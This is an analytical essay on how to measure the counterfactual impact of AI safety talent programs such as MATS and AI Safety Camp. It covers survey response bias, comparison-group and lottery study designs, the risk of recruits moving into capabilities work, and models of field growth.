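Of an estimated 157 alumni, 46% responded to the survey, and 56 of those said they were doing alignment work. The true share for all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably not far below the 78% found among respondents, since Clay's quick count from public profiles gave a similar share.

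The report also covers the counterfactual, though for publications rather than careers. The share who said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS was also 78%. It would help to know how many chose each word, because if "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" a 70% chance, MATS was responsible for between 16 and 55 of every 100 publications.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, points out that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, when MATS was paying $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into alignment research. They may be, but someone who saw no other way in would also have been willing to come unpaid. The figure is therefore better evidence of how large the stipend needs to be than of how many alumni would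 have entered the field anyway.

A few MATS alumni weren't sure the program had helped them. One probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without it and couldn't tell whether that was good. Another left feeling out of place in the safety community and less interested in it.

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. It treats the results as an upper bound because successful and engaged alumni are more likely to reply. When asked how the program had helped, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS's written summary ranks skills below connections and résumés, but skills rank first in its table.

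A program has a stronger claim to credit for teaching skills than for improving résumés. A fellow who has learned to run experiments can do work they couldn't do before, while a résumé line may only have moved them ahead of another candidate who would have done the job just as well. One reader of Thomas-Walters's post replied that a good selection process also saves employers the trouble of finding able candidates. Thomas-Walters agreed that this is a real service, even if a program adds no placements.

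### AI Safety Camp's estimate

Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp is the most serious published attempt to separate people the camp brought into AI safety from people who would have entered the field anyway. The researchers looked up the careers of 101 participants in three of the camps, rather than relying on those who chose to answer a survey. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and had since published something other than their camp project. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left 8 people, or 7.9% of the 101, whom the camp had plausibly diverted into safety research.

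Their survey produced higher figures. Of the 24 respondents, 4 said the camp was pivotal to their starting alignment research, and 8 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. But only about a tenth of participants replied. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, it was pivotal for 4 of 249 people, or 1.6%.

Sam Holton, who led the assessment, estimated with 70% confidence that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers. The familiar figure of $30,000 per new researcher assumes 10% and the camp's larger proposed budget of $300,000 for 100 participants. Other combinations of rate and budget give $6,000 to $60,000. At a rate of 1.6%, the cost would be between $37,000 and $187,000.

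Excluding experienced people is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't measure what participants would have done without the camp. It would leave out a machine-learning researcher who had never thought about safety before the camp, but could still count a beginner who had already decided on a safety career. Holton acknowledges that the camp attracts people already interested in the subject, but had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed and was surprised by how many people said they owed their position to the camp.

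### The missing comparison group

In 2026, Thomas-Walters examined 17 talent programs, including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR and Anthropic's own fellowship. He used AI to find their published results and then checked each figure. None of the programs had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave the full cost of each outcome. LASR Labs reported that 90% of its alumni had gone into AI safety or security, but it published this figure only in recruitment posts. Most of these programs already have what they need for a better study, because they score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details.

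Kairos's recent review is typical of how programs estimate their share of the credit. *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety* reports that about 80 people took full-time roles at core safety organisations after its programs. An AI agent searched for these people and staff checked each one. Kairos believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of the people hadn't attended any other organisation's programs. That is a good reason not to share the credit with another program, but these people might have entered the field without any program.

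Ryan Kidd of MATS responded to the audit by saying that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never published the results. Kidd suspected that AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had no need to. Kidd would welcome independent evaluation by a capable team but thought Coefficient Giving's staff might currently do it better, since judging this work takes a detailed understanding of the research. Other readers objected that choosing between grants is a different skill from measuring what a program caused, and that nobody can check an unpublished analysis.

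The audit soon prompted ML4Good, which runs AI safety training programs, to publish its own impact assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome. The assessment still has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to include one for its next cohort.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design for programs that rank applicants by score and admit those above a line. Applicants just above and just below the line should be almost equally able and motivated, so if many more of those just above it are working in safety eighteen months later, the program is the likely reason. If some applicants above the line decline and some below it get in later, evaluators must divide the gap in outcomes by the gap in attendance. For example, if 80% of those just above the line attended and 20% of those just below did, a 12-point gap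 in the share working in safety implies that attending had a 20-point effect.

Comparing everyone who got in with everyone who didn't would be much less reliable than comparing applicants close to the cutoff. Researchers made both comparisons using records from six research funders in Europe and North America. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of those who won a first grant later won a second, while 15% of those who lost later won a grant. Among applicants close to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the apparent benefit of a first grant therefore came from differences between the applicants.

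In the same data, grant winners did better later mainly because they applied again more often, not because reviewers scored them higher. If rejection by a fellowship also discourages people from trying again, a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants will count the harm of rejection as part of the fellowship's benefit, and so overstate what the field gains from having the fellowship.

Rejected applicants also go elsewhere. Jacob and Lefgren's *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* studied people who applied to the US National Institutes of Health for postdoctoral training grants between 1980 and 2000. A grant led to about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 20%. The paper suggests that the effect may be so modest partly because rejected researchers found other funding. A rejected MATS applicant may likewise join another fellowship, in which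 case comparing accepted and rejected applicants measures how much better MATS is than the alternative. In the earlier example where either program is enough, that difference would be 0.1 of a career, even though removing both programs would lose 0.8.

It would be hard to estimate the effect of MATS by comparing applicants just above and below a cut-off. For its summer 2026 program, MATS (2026) scored the materials of applicants who had passed a first screen, and roughly the top 600 went on to apply to individual mentors, who ranked them. About 120 of the original 2,200 applicants received offers. The cut-off at 600 was sharp, but mentors almost never ranked anyone close to it, so applicants on either side had almost no chance of taking part. Offers depended on the mentors' rankings, which were separate for each research stream.

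The 63 or so people on the waiting list would make a more useful comparison group. They were close to getting in, and MATS's analysis suggests that small differences between applicants predict little. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in how mentors later rated the fellows.

With 120 people accepted and 63 waitlisted, a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point gap between the two groups in the share working in safety. That would be enough to detect the 60- and 30-point gaps in the first two rows of the table at the start of this section, but not the 10-point gap in the third. Thomas-Walters expects most single programs to be too small for the cut-off design and would prefer to pool several. Kairos's planned Talent Commons, a shared database of participants and applicants who agree to be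 included, could make pooling easier.

Someone who has worked with ML4Good also objected that its programs run mostly for the sake of the three best participants in a group of about fifteen, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined, and that the cut-off design doesn't measure the effect on those three. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Both points seem right. But if a program speeds up one exceptional researcher by a year, that may be worth more than anything it does for people near the cut-off, and comparing borderline applicants would miss it.

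### Drawing lots

Choosing participants by lottery removes the doubt about whether the accepted and rejected applicants were alike. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two randomised trials, one of one-hour advice calls (134 applicants) and one of a nine-week online course (321 applicants). In each trial, the organisation turned away about half the applicants at random.

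Six months later, invited applicants reported more promising changes on most measures than rejected applicants did, and a check of LinkedIn profiles gave similar results. But more of the rejected applicants did not complete the second survey, so the remaining groups were no longer alike. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers calls the evidence tentative. A commenter who had advised on the study recommended tracking people on LinkedIn for longer and paying them well to answer surveys.

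After the audit, another reader suggested that MATS randomise one round of admissions. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, that a slightly worse cohort could be a serious loss when AGI may be only a few years away, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters pointed out that a study of past applicants would avoid the first two problems because it wouldn't change who was admitted.

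A partial lottery would also meet some of Kidd's objections. Mentors could choose 80 fellows outright and name another 80 they would be equally happy to take, and MATS could fill its last 40 places by drawing lots among the second 80. No mentor would have to work with a fellow they didn't want. One round would probably be enough to detect an effect of 30 percentage points, but detecting a 10-point effect would take about eight rounds. The result would also apply only to the people in the draw, not to the 80 chosen outright.

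Neither design accounts for competition for jobs. Suppose 40 winners and 40 losers of the draw apply for the same 40 posts, and the winners get 30 of them because they have MATS on their résumés. The comparison would show a 50-percentage-point gap in hiring, although the field would have filled 40 posts either way. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who the other finalists were and what the managers would have done if the chosen candidate had not applied. 80,000 Hours has come closest by reporting 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

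### Arriving a year sooner

Some people who would have entered the field anyway enter it earlier because of a program. Ariel Gil's work at AI Standards Lab began as an AI Safety Camp project. In a testimonial for *Funding Case AI Safety Camp 11*, Gil guesses that finding full-time work in the field would have taken at least another year without the camp.

The camp then added a year of work rather than a whole career, as with the friend who would have come unprompted a year later. The table below is for the fellowship with 100 alumni, 80 of whom work in safety. It shows the total years of work added if useful careers last ten years or three, assuming that everyone who would have come anyway came a year sooner.

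| Would have worked in safety anyway | Years added, ten-year careers | Years added, three-year careers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 620 | 200 |
| 50 | 350 | 140 |
| 70 | 170 | 100 |

When we counted only added careers, the top row was six times as good as the bottom row. Now it is less than four times as good with ten-year careers, and only twice as good with three-year careers. In the bottom right cell, 70 of the 100 years come from people who would have joined anyway. Kidd's defence of MATS, that its main purpose is speed, is therefore stronger the sooner one expects AI to take over the research.

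A year is probably an overestimate, though. In MATS's 2024 survey, only 10% of alumni said the program had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. If the average gain is three months, the last column falls to 185, 103 and 48 years, and the top row is again about four times the bottom one.

An evaluator with a comparison group wouldn't have to decide who was an added researcher and who was merely early. If A(t) is the share of accepted applicants working in safety t years after the decision, and B(t) is the share of the comparison group, then over T years

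years of work added per participant = ∫₀ᵀ (A(t) − B(t)) dt

If the gap averages 40 percentage points in the first year, 20 in the second and 10 in the third, the program has so far added 0.7 years of work in the field per participant, or 70 years for a cohort of 100. If the gap then closes, the program mostly brought people into the field sooner. If it stays at 10 points, about one participant in ten would not be in the field without the program.

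## What growth can damage

A recruit may go on to make AI more powerful or make other people's research worse. The estimates so far count every extra year of work as a gain, but these years should be subtracted. If a program's losses outweigh its gains, its multiplier is negative, and recruiting more effectively for it does more harm.

### Recruits who make AI more capable

Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. Suppose s recruits go into safety research for each one who goes into capabilities research, and one capabilities researcher does k times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. Then

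net gain from s + 1 recruits = s − k

In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that its alumni include 8 people in safety roles for every 1 in a capabilities role. If each person in a capabilities role cancels out the work of k people in safety roles, recruiting at that ratio does net harm only when k is greater than 8. But it can be a worse choice than research even when k is well below 8. At k = 6, nine recruits add only as much as two safety researchers.

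The ratio describes where alumni work, which may differ from what the program changed. The table starts with 100 alumni, of whom 80 work in safety, 10 in capabilities and 10 elsewhere. These numbers fit both Kidd's ratio and the figure MATS gives applicants, which is about 80% in safety or security. Each other row changes the count, and the last column shows how large k must be for the program to do harm.

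| Who counts | Safety | Capabilities | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by current role | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving out 50 who would have worked in safety anyway | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Also leaving out 5 who would have worked in capabilities anyway | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Everyone, with safety staff at for-profit companies moved to capabilities | 58 | 32 | 1.8 |

The last row uses a figure from Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), which says that 22% of alumni do safety work at for-profit companies. Some critics think such work mainly makes the companies look responsible. Kidd disagrees but calls the concern valid.

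The evidence on how many alumni work in capabilities is thin. In the 2024 survey by MATS, one of 72 respondents reported working in capabilities, and two more alumni reported the same too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The third supported safety startups at an incubator, which does not seem to be capabilities work.

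Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five capabilities researchers. Most fellows were graduate students in technical subjects who would have worked in AI anyway, MATS advertised mainly in safety circles, and industry internships paid much more. But if 80% of the 63 fellows from winter 2023–24 went into safety, and the 8 to 1 ratio of safety to capabilities applied to them, about six went into capabilities. Kidd's separate estimate that 2% of alumni do capabilities work at leading AI companies would put the number at about one.

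### How much harm one capabilities researcher does

In 2023, Kidd thought that adding one typical MATS fellow to safety work was worth adding 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, which puts k between 0.1 and 0.2. Kidd argued that most capabilities researchers did work with little bearing on dangerous AI, such as image generation, and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. In the discussion of Bergal's post, Kidd raised the estimate to about 100, though 10 still seemed reasonable. At 100, k is 0.01, and eight safety researchers outweigh one capabilities researcher by a factor of 800.

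Another commenter illustrated the reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the recruits went into capabilities research.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the ratio matters. Suppose dangerous AI arrives once C capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work, W. They take W ÷ C years, and in that time S safety researchers produce

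safety research before the deadline = S × W ÷ C

Adding 500 people to each group then raises the total by 43%, even though the deadline comes sooner. One more safety researcher raises the total by a fraction 1/S, and one more capabilities researcher lowers it by about 1/C. k is therefore S ÷ C, which is 0.1 with the invented numbers. One alumnus in capabilities would cancel out eight in safety only if that person sped up AI 80 times as much as the average capabilities researcher.

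This calculation assumes that safety research does good and that progress depends on the number of researchers, though it also depends on computing power. People who reject Kidd's exchange rate mostly dispute the first assumption. One commenter worried about research that makes current models reliable enough to sell but won't work on much more capable ones. On this view, such research speeds the arrival of those more capable models without making them safer, so whoever does it should be counted as a capabilities researcher, whatever their job title. The commenter no longer held the most extreme version of this view but knew people who did.

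So if most of the supposed safety researchers do no good, recruiting can be a mistake even if the average capabilities researcher does little harm. Nobody in the discussion offered a measurement of k.

Recruiting people into AI safety can have the opposite of the intended effect. From 2018 to 2020, a commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* helped recruit at workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organisation. The commenter's clearest success was a participant who seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, that person left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and has stayed there. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. Kidd replied that some MATS alumni might also have joined companies where going to work will look like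 a mistake in a few years.

### The founding of the AI companies

The largest charge against field-building is about harm it may already have done. A commenter on Bergal's post argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, results of efforts to get people working on existential risk. The commenter thought that field-building has probably done far more harm than good so far if those companies count, but that it wasn't clear they should.

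If the charge is right, an average like 8 to 1 is of little use, because a founder and a junior engineer each add one to the capabilities column, but the founder's k might be in the thousands. *AI safety undervalues founders* has the same problem. Kidd estimates that AI safety has produced about 150 organisations that promote safety, and knows of only two startups from the field that sell training material for making models more capable. A critic asked whether the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind weren't the central examples of AI safety founders. Including those three companies could reverse the conclusion, even though it would hardly change the count of organisations.

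The evidence about what alignment researchers did inside the companies is much better than the evidence about why the companies exist. *What just happened?*, by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, traces several advances to people who justified their work partly on safety grounds. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips, and argued that alignment research needed stronger language models. Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Several alignment researchers also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Someone on that team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web", and the researchers had worked on WebGPT because looking things up might make models more honest.

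Christiano has argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's impact, because training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. *What just happened?* counters with OpenAI's tests, in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model over 100 times its size that had learned only from examples. That is good evidence that RLHF made models more useful, but it doesn't show how much later a product like ChatGPT would have appeared without alignment researchers.

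In the simple calculation above, a safety researcher's work does net harm if it advances capabilities more than ten times as much as an average capabilities researcher's work. A few of the people behind GPT-3 and RLHF may well have passed that mark, and a survey of alumni would have counted them all as safety researchers. But we can't infer from their careers what a student group or fellowship caused. Christiano, for instance, was already writing on LessWrong in 2010, long before most of today's programs began. The researcher who wrote the history also isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and objects more firmly to trusting people with great power when they tend to achieve the opposite of their stated aims.

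Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, thinks effective altruism as a whole is doing large harm. Even so, Habryka's reply to the charge was that field-building had plausibly, but not obviously, done more harm than good. Habryka argued that anyone who blames field-building for all the companies must also credit it for everything else that came from the same movement. That includes a long public record of taking the dangers seriously, which Habryka thought might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

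Bergal agreed with this reasoning and went further. Bergal thought that a world without the movement would face the same risks with less understanding of them, and that slower progress would not have added much time that anyone would have used well.

How people would have used the extra time matters a great deal. Suppose the movement brought dangerous AI forward from 20 years away to 15. If only the total amount of safety research counts, the movement makes up for the lost years by raising yearly research by a third, and a movement that created most of the field has surely done that. But governments also need time, and some research can't start until earlier work is finished. Someone who thinks the world would have used those five years wisely can reject Bergal's conclusion without disputing any fact about the companies, though both positions depend on a judgement about what would have happened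 without the movement.

Whether field-building has been good or bad overall so far matters less for somebody choosing a job now. Bergal points out that so many people and so much money have entered AI for other reasons that new field-building can speed it up much less than early field-building could. Another program could therefore be good overall even if the average effect so far has been bad. The exception is a program that might produce another founder of a leading AI company.

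### Lower standards and fashionable topics

Growth can also damage a field even if nobody leaves it for capabilities work. According to Kidd, an influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality. Kidd thinks funders sometimes held back new organisations on purpose, while the leading AI companies kept doubling or tripling each year.

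A fall in average quality isn't harmful in itself. If 1,000 researchers each produce one unit of research and 500 newcomers each produce 0.4, the average falls to 0.8 while the total rises from 1,000 to 1,200. The newcomers do harm only if they lower the original researchers' output by more than a fifth. Kidd makes the same point without numbers and adds that funders and selective programs can keep their standards high even if many weak applicants arrive.

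A commenter who hires for Lightcone, evidently Habryka, argued that people whom the field attracts and then rejects think it owes them something, and that some will learn to game its tests or press for lower standards. The commenter compared this with pressure on elite universities to admit more students and inflate grades. Kidd hadn't felt much pressure of this kind and pointed to MATS's falling acceptance rate. But the rate would fall whether MATS was attracting better applicants or more people who wanted a prestigious line on their résumé, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

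They also disagreed about whether MATS fellows had already got worse. The commenter thought it obvious that the typical fellow had declined over several cohorts, and claimed that half of them could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disputed that claim and replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all risen, but had no charts ready. Kidd also agreed that more mentors now look mainly for skill at carrying out research. Ratings from a changing group of mentors are hard to compare, so the commenter asked whether MATS could show them separately for each mentor.

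Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth programs gave the only direct comparison. They guessed that quality had slipped slightly, with fewer very impressive fellows but also fewer very incompetent ones. Some fellows in the eighth program had apparently never thought much about the risk to human survival, but most were very concerned about it. One person's impression of two cohorts is weak evidence, but it suggests that Kidd and the critic may each be right about the quality they care about. Fellows could be getting better at experiments while fewer arrive with long-held views about the danger.

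MATS has tried to protect independent judgement. It required early fellows to write a plan explaining which danger their project addressed and how it would help, and told them to learn their mentors' views without deferring to them. Kidd also described mixing fellows from different research streams in shared housing and discussion groups. Kidd's post doesn't report whether any of this worked.

Some critics worry more about the choice of problems. One argued that multipliers are easy to overestimate because recruits slip from the real problem to an easier, useless one. In the earlier formula for the multiplier, such recruits still count towards n, but the useful research each produces, a, is close to zero. The critic also accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the hard problems. Kidd explained that the accusation referred to two mentors and that a committee of experts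 had advised on the decision. The critic conceded that their original comment was a low-effort attack and called MATS the best-run organisation they had come across, but still thought that most of the alignment field chooses its problems badly.

A MATS mentor suggested why this might happen even if nobody wants it to. Fellows need a project they can show to employers within three months, so a quick experiment is better for their careers than a long attempt to understand something difficult. Most projects at one poster session seemed shallow to the mentor, who had spent a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking, had produced a few blog posts, and was now looking for fellows who would be happy to do the same. Many growing fields probably have this problem, but impressions from one poster session aren't enough to show that growth caused it.

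### Telling good field-building from bad

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists other possible harms. Field-builders can misrepresent the main ideas to a wide audience, put off people who might have been sympathetic, or give power to someone who makes the field worse. Bergal counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, among the substantial negatives but still thinks the good has far outweighed the harm. Bergal advises judging each kind of program separately, so a person can be sceptical of some field-building and keen on the rest.

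Habryka goes further and thinks some kinds of field-building are predictably very good and others predictably very bad, although individual organisations will differ from their type. The bad kinds undo what the good kinds achieve. When asked how to tell them apart, Habryka offered a rough test. A program is probably bad if it mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and probably good if their main incentive will be to help others understand what is happening, with some check on whether their beliefs are accurate.

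By this test, a fellowship that places many of its alumni at AI companies looks worse than its 8 to 1 ratio suggests, even if they all join safety teams. A forum or a group that teaches people to assess the arguments looks better. The test also favours Lightcone's own work. Habryka offered to register predictions about which kinds of field-building would turn out well, but didn't say which in the discussion.

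The test is still useful to someone choosing between field-building jobs, because they can apply it before accepting one. They can look up where the last two cohorts went to work and ask what those employers promote people for.

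## Whether the advantage shrinks as the field grows

Even a program with a good record may be worth less than it was five years ago, because the field it recruits for is larger. A recruit who joins a group of fifty can change how fast the whole group grows, while one who joins a field near its maximum size mostly takes a place that somebody else would have filled. Cotton-Barratt quantified this difference in a 2015 model of movement growth.

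### Moving the growth curve forward

Imagine a graph of a movement's size that rises for years and then levels off at its eventual size. In the model, an extra recruit slides the whole curve slightly to the left, so the movement reaches each later size a little sooner. The extra work is the area between the old curve and the new one. That gap is equally wide at every size still to come, so

extra work = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

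Cotton-Barratt's example is a movement of 10,000 people that grows by 10 a day and will stop at 100,000. Ten extra recruits equal one day's growth, so they bring all later growth forward by a day. The gain is a day's work from each of the 90,000 people still to come, which is about 250 years of one person's work, or 25 years per recruit. Each recruit is worth only 2.5 years if the movement will stop at 20,000, but 2,500 years if it will reach 10 million.

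A recruit who stays for thirty years could be worth only 2.5 because, once the movement is full, that recruit occupies a place that another person would have taken. The recruiter therefore gets credit only for filling the place sooner.

One recruit gains the movement 1 ÷ (people added per year) of a year, so the formula becomes

years of work per recruit = (eventual size − current size) ÷ people added per year

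The value of field-building falls to zero as the movement approaches its maximum size. It is higher when growth is slow, because one person is a larger share of a year's growth.

The model depends on the field's eventual size, which nobody knows. Cotton-Barratt's guesses for effective altruism ranged from 50,000 to 50 million people. The average outcome was more than three times the middle one, because a small chance of a huge movement raised the average so much.

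Two of Cotton-Barratt's caveats lower the value of a recruit. If outside events drive a movement's growth, one more member hardly speeds it up. And an organiser who signs up people who were about to join anyway depletes the pool of likely recruits without replenishing it, so the true effect can be as little as a tenth of the apparent one. For reasons like these, Cotton-Barratt divided the time gained by four when estimating the value of a new effective altruist.

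Recruiting can also reduce the field's eventual size. Suppose a movement of 10,000 people is on course to reach a million, and a controversial stunt attracts 300 people but permanently puts off 1% of those who might have joined. The movement gains a month's growth but ends up 10,000 people smaller. Twenty years after the movement levels off, the stunt has prevented more than twice as much work as it created. People who expect a deadline long before the field levels off have less reason to worry about this.

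### Applying the formula to AI safety

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed recent count, found about 600 people working full-time in technical AI safety and 500 in other AI safety work. The first number was growing by 21% a year and the second by about 30%, which adds roughly 275 people a year to a field of 1,100.

The table shows how much a recruit is worth at different eventual sizes of the field. The past projects in it come from a comment under the count, and ChatGPT supplied their headcounts.

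| Eventual size | For comparison | Years of work per recruit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | Twice the 2025 count | 4 |
| 3,000 | Researchers on the Human Genome Project | 7 |
| 11,000 | Ten times the 2025 count | 36 |
| 15,000 | Collaborators on CERN's particle collider | 51 |
| 400,000 | The Apollo program | 1,450 |

These values shrink quickly. After one more year of growth at the same rates, the field would have about 1,380 people and be adding 350 a year. A recruit would then be worth 2.4 years instead of 4 if the field stops at 2,200, and 28 instead of 36 if it stops at 11,000. In this model, the advantage of recruiting falls as the field grows, but how much remains depends almost entirely on the size at which the field stops growing, which nobody has measured.

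The growth rates are uncertain too. McAleese reports that the history of non-technical work fits a straight line well, which doesn't have a constant percentage rate. McAleese's previous count, in 2022, found 400 people in all, so the average increase between the two counts was about 230 a year. At that rate, a recruit would be worth 5 or 42 years instead of 4 or 36, though some of the increase comes from organisations that the first count missed.

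In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt wrote that the model omits something important. Larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so doubling a movement's size may produce much less than double the value. People also differ in how much they can contribute to a given problem, so the ideal community might include as many as possible of those very well placed to help and few others. For some problems, that could be quite a small group.

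Coordination costs change the comparison only moderately, because they reduce both a recruit's value and what another researcher adds. If doubling the field raises its output by 74% instead of 100%, then with a ceiling of 11,000 people, a recruit's value falls from 36 to about 27 times what one more researcher would add this year. Unequal ability could matter much more, because if the best-suited people have already joined, the remaining 9,900 may do far less work than the formula assumes.

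### Who the count leaves out

McAleese looked at organisations' websites, LinkedIn pages and publications, then made an intuitive guess at how many people worked on safety at each organisation. The count leaves out researchers who spend part of their time on safety in an ordinary university department or company team. The technical total includes some people who don't do research, such as 20 at MATS and 18 at Constellation.

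The figures for the AI companies look especially low. The two lists count about 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. In March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimated safety staffing at the leading companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the estimate was about 373 people at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese's lists count 25. Mentat warns that nobody defined what counts as safety work, so some of the difference may come only from how people were labelled.

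BlueDot's claim that nearly 1,000 of its alumni have full-time AI safety roles is another sign that the count of 1,100 is too low. If both figures used the same definition, almost everyone in the field would have taken a BlueDot course.

A reader noticed that McAleese's newer figures for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, and inferred that the current figure might be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that the increase came partly from a change of method. For the older figures, McAleese assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, but for the newer ones used each organisation's present size for every year since its founding.

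If the field has been undercounted, it is closer to its ceiling and a recruit is worth less. If it really had 2,200 people and was adding 550 a year, a recruit would be worth 16 years with a ceiling of 11,000, less than half the earlier figure, and nothing with a ceiling of 2,200.

### If the deadline comes before the field is full

The formula counts all the work people do until the field reaches its eventual size. If a deadline comes first, the formula uses the field's size at the deadline instead.

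If the field grows 25% a year, 1,100 people become about 3,360 in five years. If the deadline comes then, a recruit is worth about 8 years of work, even if the field would eventually have become as large as the Apollo program. With three years left, a recruit is worth 4 years. A recruit is worth 36 years if the field reaches 11,000 people, which would take more than ten years at this rate. If the field instead adds a steady 275 people a year and has five years left, a recruit is worth exactly five years, the same as the recruit's own work.

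The compounding factor from the earlier growth model gives about 9 years for the five-year case, nearly the same answer. The results differ slightly because that model adds people continuously rather than once a year.

At eight years per recruit, a full-time field-builder matches an average researcher by adding one person every eight years. Dividing by four, as Cotton-Barratt did, raises the requirement to one person every two years. A good program can still meet that, but it is much harder than the one person every thirty years required in the simple argument about recruiting a friend.

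### What stops a field from growing

The ceiling in the model is a number with no specified cause. A real field stops growing when it runs out of something, such as mentors, jobs, money or suitable people, and more recruiting helps only when the shortage is of suitable people.

Suppose a field can supervise 275 newcomers a year and 400 suitable people want to join. Recruitment and supervision are both field-building, but this field is short of supervision. A recruiter who raises the 400 to 410 doesn't increase the number who join, and helps only if the extra ten are better than the people they displace. An experienced researcher who agrees to supervise two more newcomers lets two more people join.

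Employers describe roughly this situation. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many technical organisations said they had too few senior people to supervise juniors, even when they had the money to hire. They therefore looked for people who could work independently from the start, and relied heavily on references from colleagues they trusted. A few large organisations had enough senior staff to grow but were constrained by internal limits on headcount.

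More people offer to mentor than you might expect from these interviews. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in its summer 2022 program, but only 27% of those who offered for winter 2026. The shortage may be of good mentors, or of places for fellows to work with them. Supervising a fellow for twelve weeks is a smaller commitment than managing an employee for years, so a field could have plenty of mentors for its fellowships but too few managers for the people who complete them.

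Other organisations say that people are scarcer than money. METR, which tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, offers salaries of up to $503,000 and still can't hire as many people as it wants. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) relays a Business Insider interview in which METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said she would ideally make the team many times larger, and that METR could raise the money but couldn't find the people. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, up from the 31 McAleese had counted the year before, so it was probably growing more slowly than the field as a whole.

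New donors could make this imbalance worse. 80,000 Hours thinks an Anthropic IPO could bring a surge of donations to AI safety, though this is far from guaranteed. The money would let organisations hire more people, which would make training people more valuable.

In the model, extra money makes each recruit more valuable if it raises the ceiling. At $300,000 per post, an extra $300 million a year would pay for 1,000 more people and add 3.6 years to the value of each recruit. But if the field has too few managers to supervise those 1,000 people, the money may only raise the salaries of people already in it.

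In 2015, Cotton-Barratt thought that a lack of credible research was limiting interest in existential risk, so doing such research was one of the best ways to attract people. AI safety papers now appear regularly at leading conferences, according to 80,000 Hours. One more good paper therefore probably adds less to the field's credibility than it would have in 2015, which is a reason for the advantage of specialised field-building to grow rather than shrink.

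### The example of academia

Universities show what can happen when a profession keeps training people after it has stopped growing. *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson, 2013) defines the academic reproduction number as the number of new PhDs a professor produces over a career. For American engineering professors, it was 7.8. If the number of professorships stays constant, only one of those graduates can replace the professor, so about 12.8% of graduates can get academic posts.

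A later study, *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024), covers 2006 to 2021. It estimates that professors train an average of 8.1 PhDs each over a 20-year career, by dividing each year's PhDs by the number of professors and multiplying by 20. A graduate's chance of a professorship fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then stayed between 11% and 12%. The poor odds didn't lead universities to train fewer people per professor.

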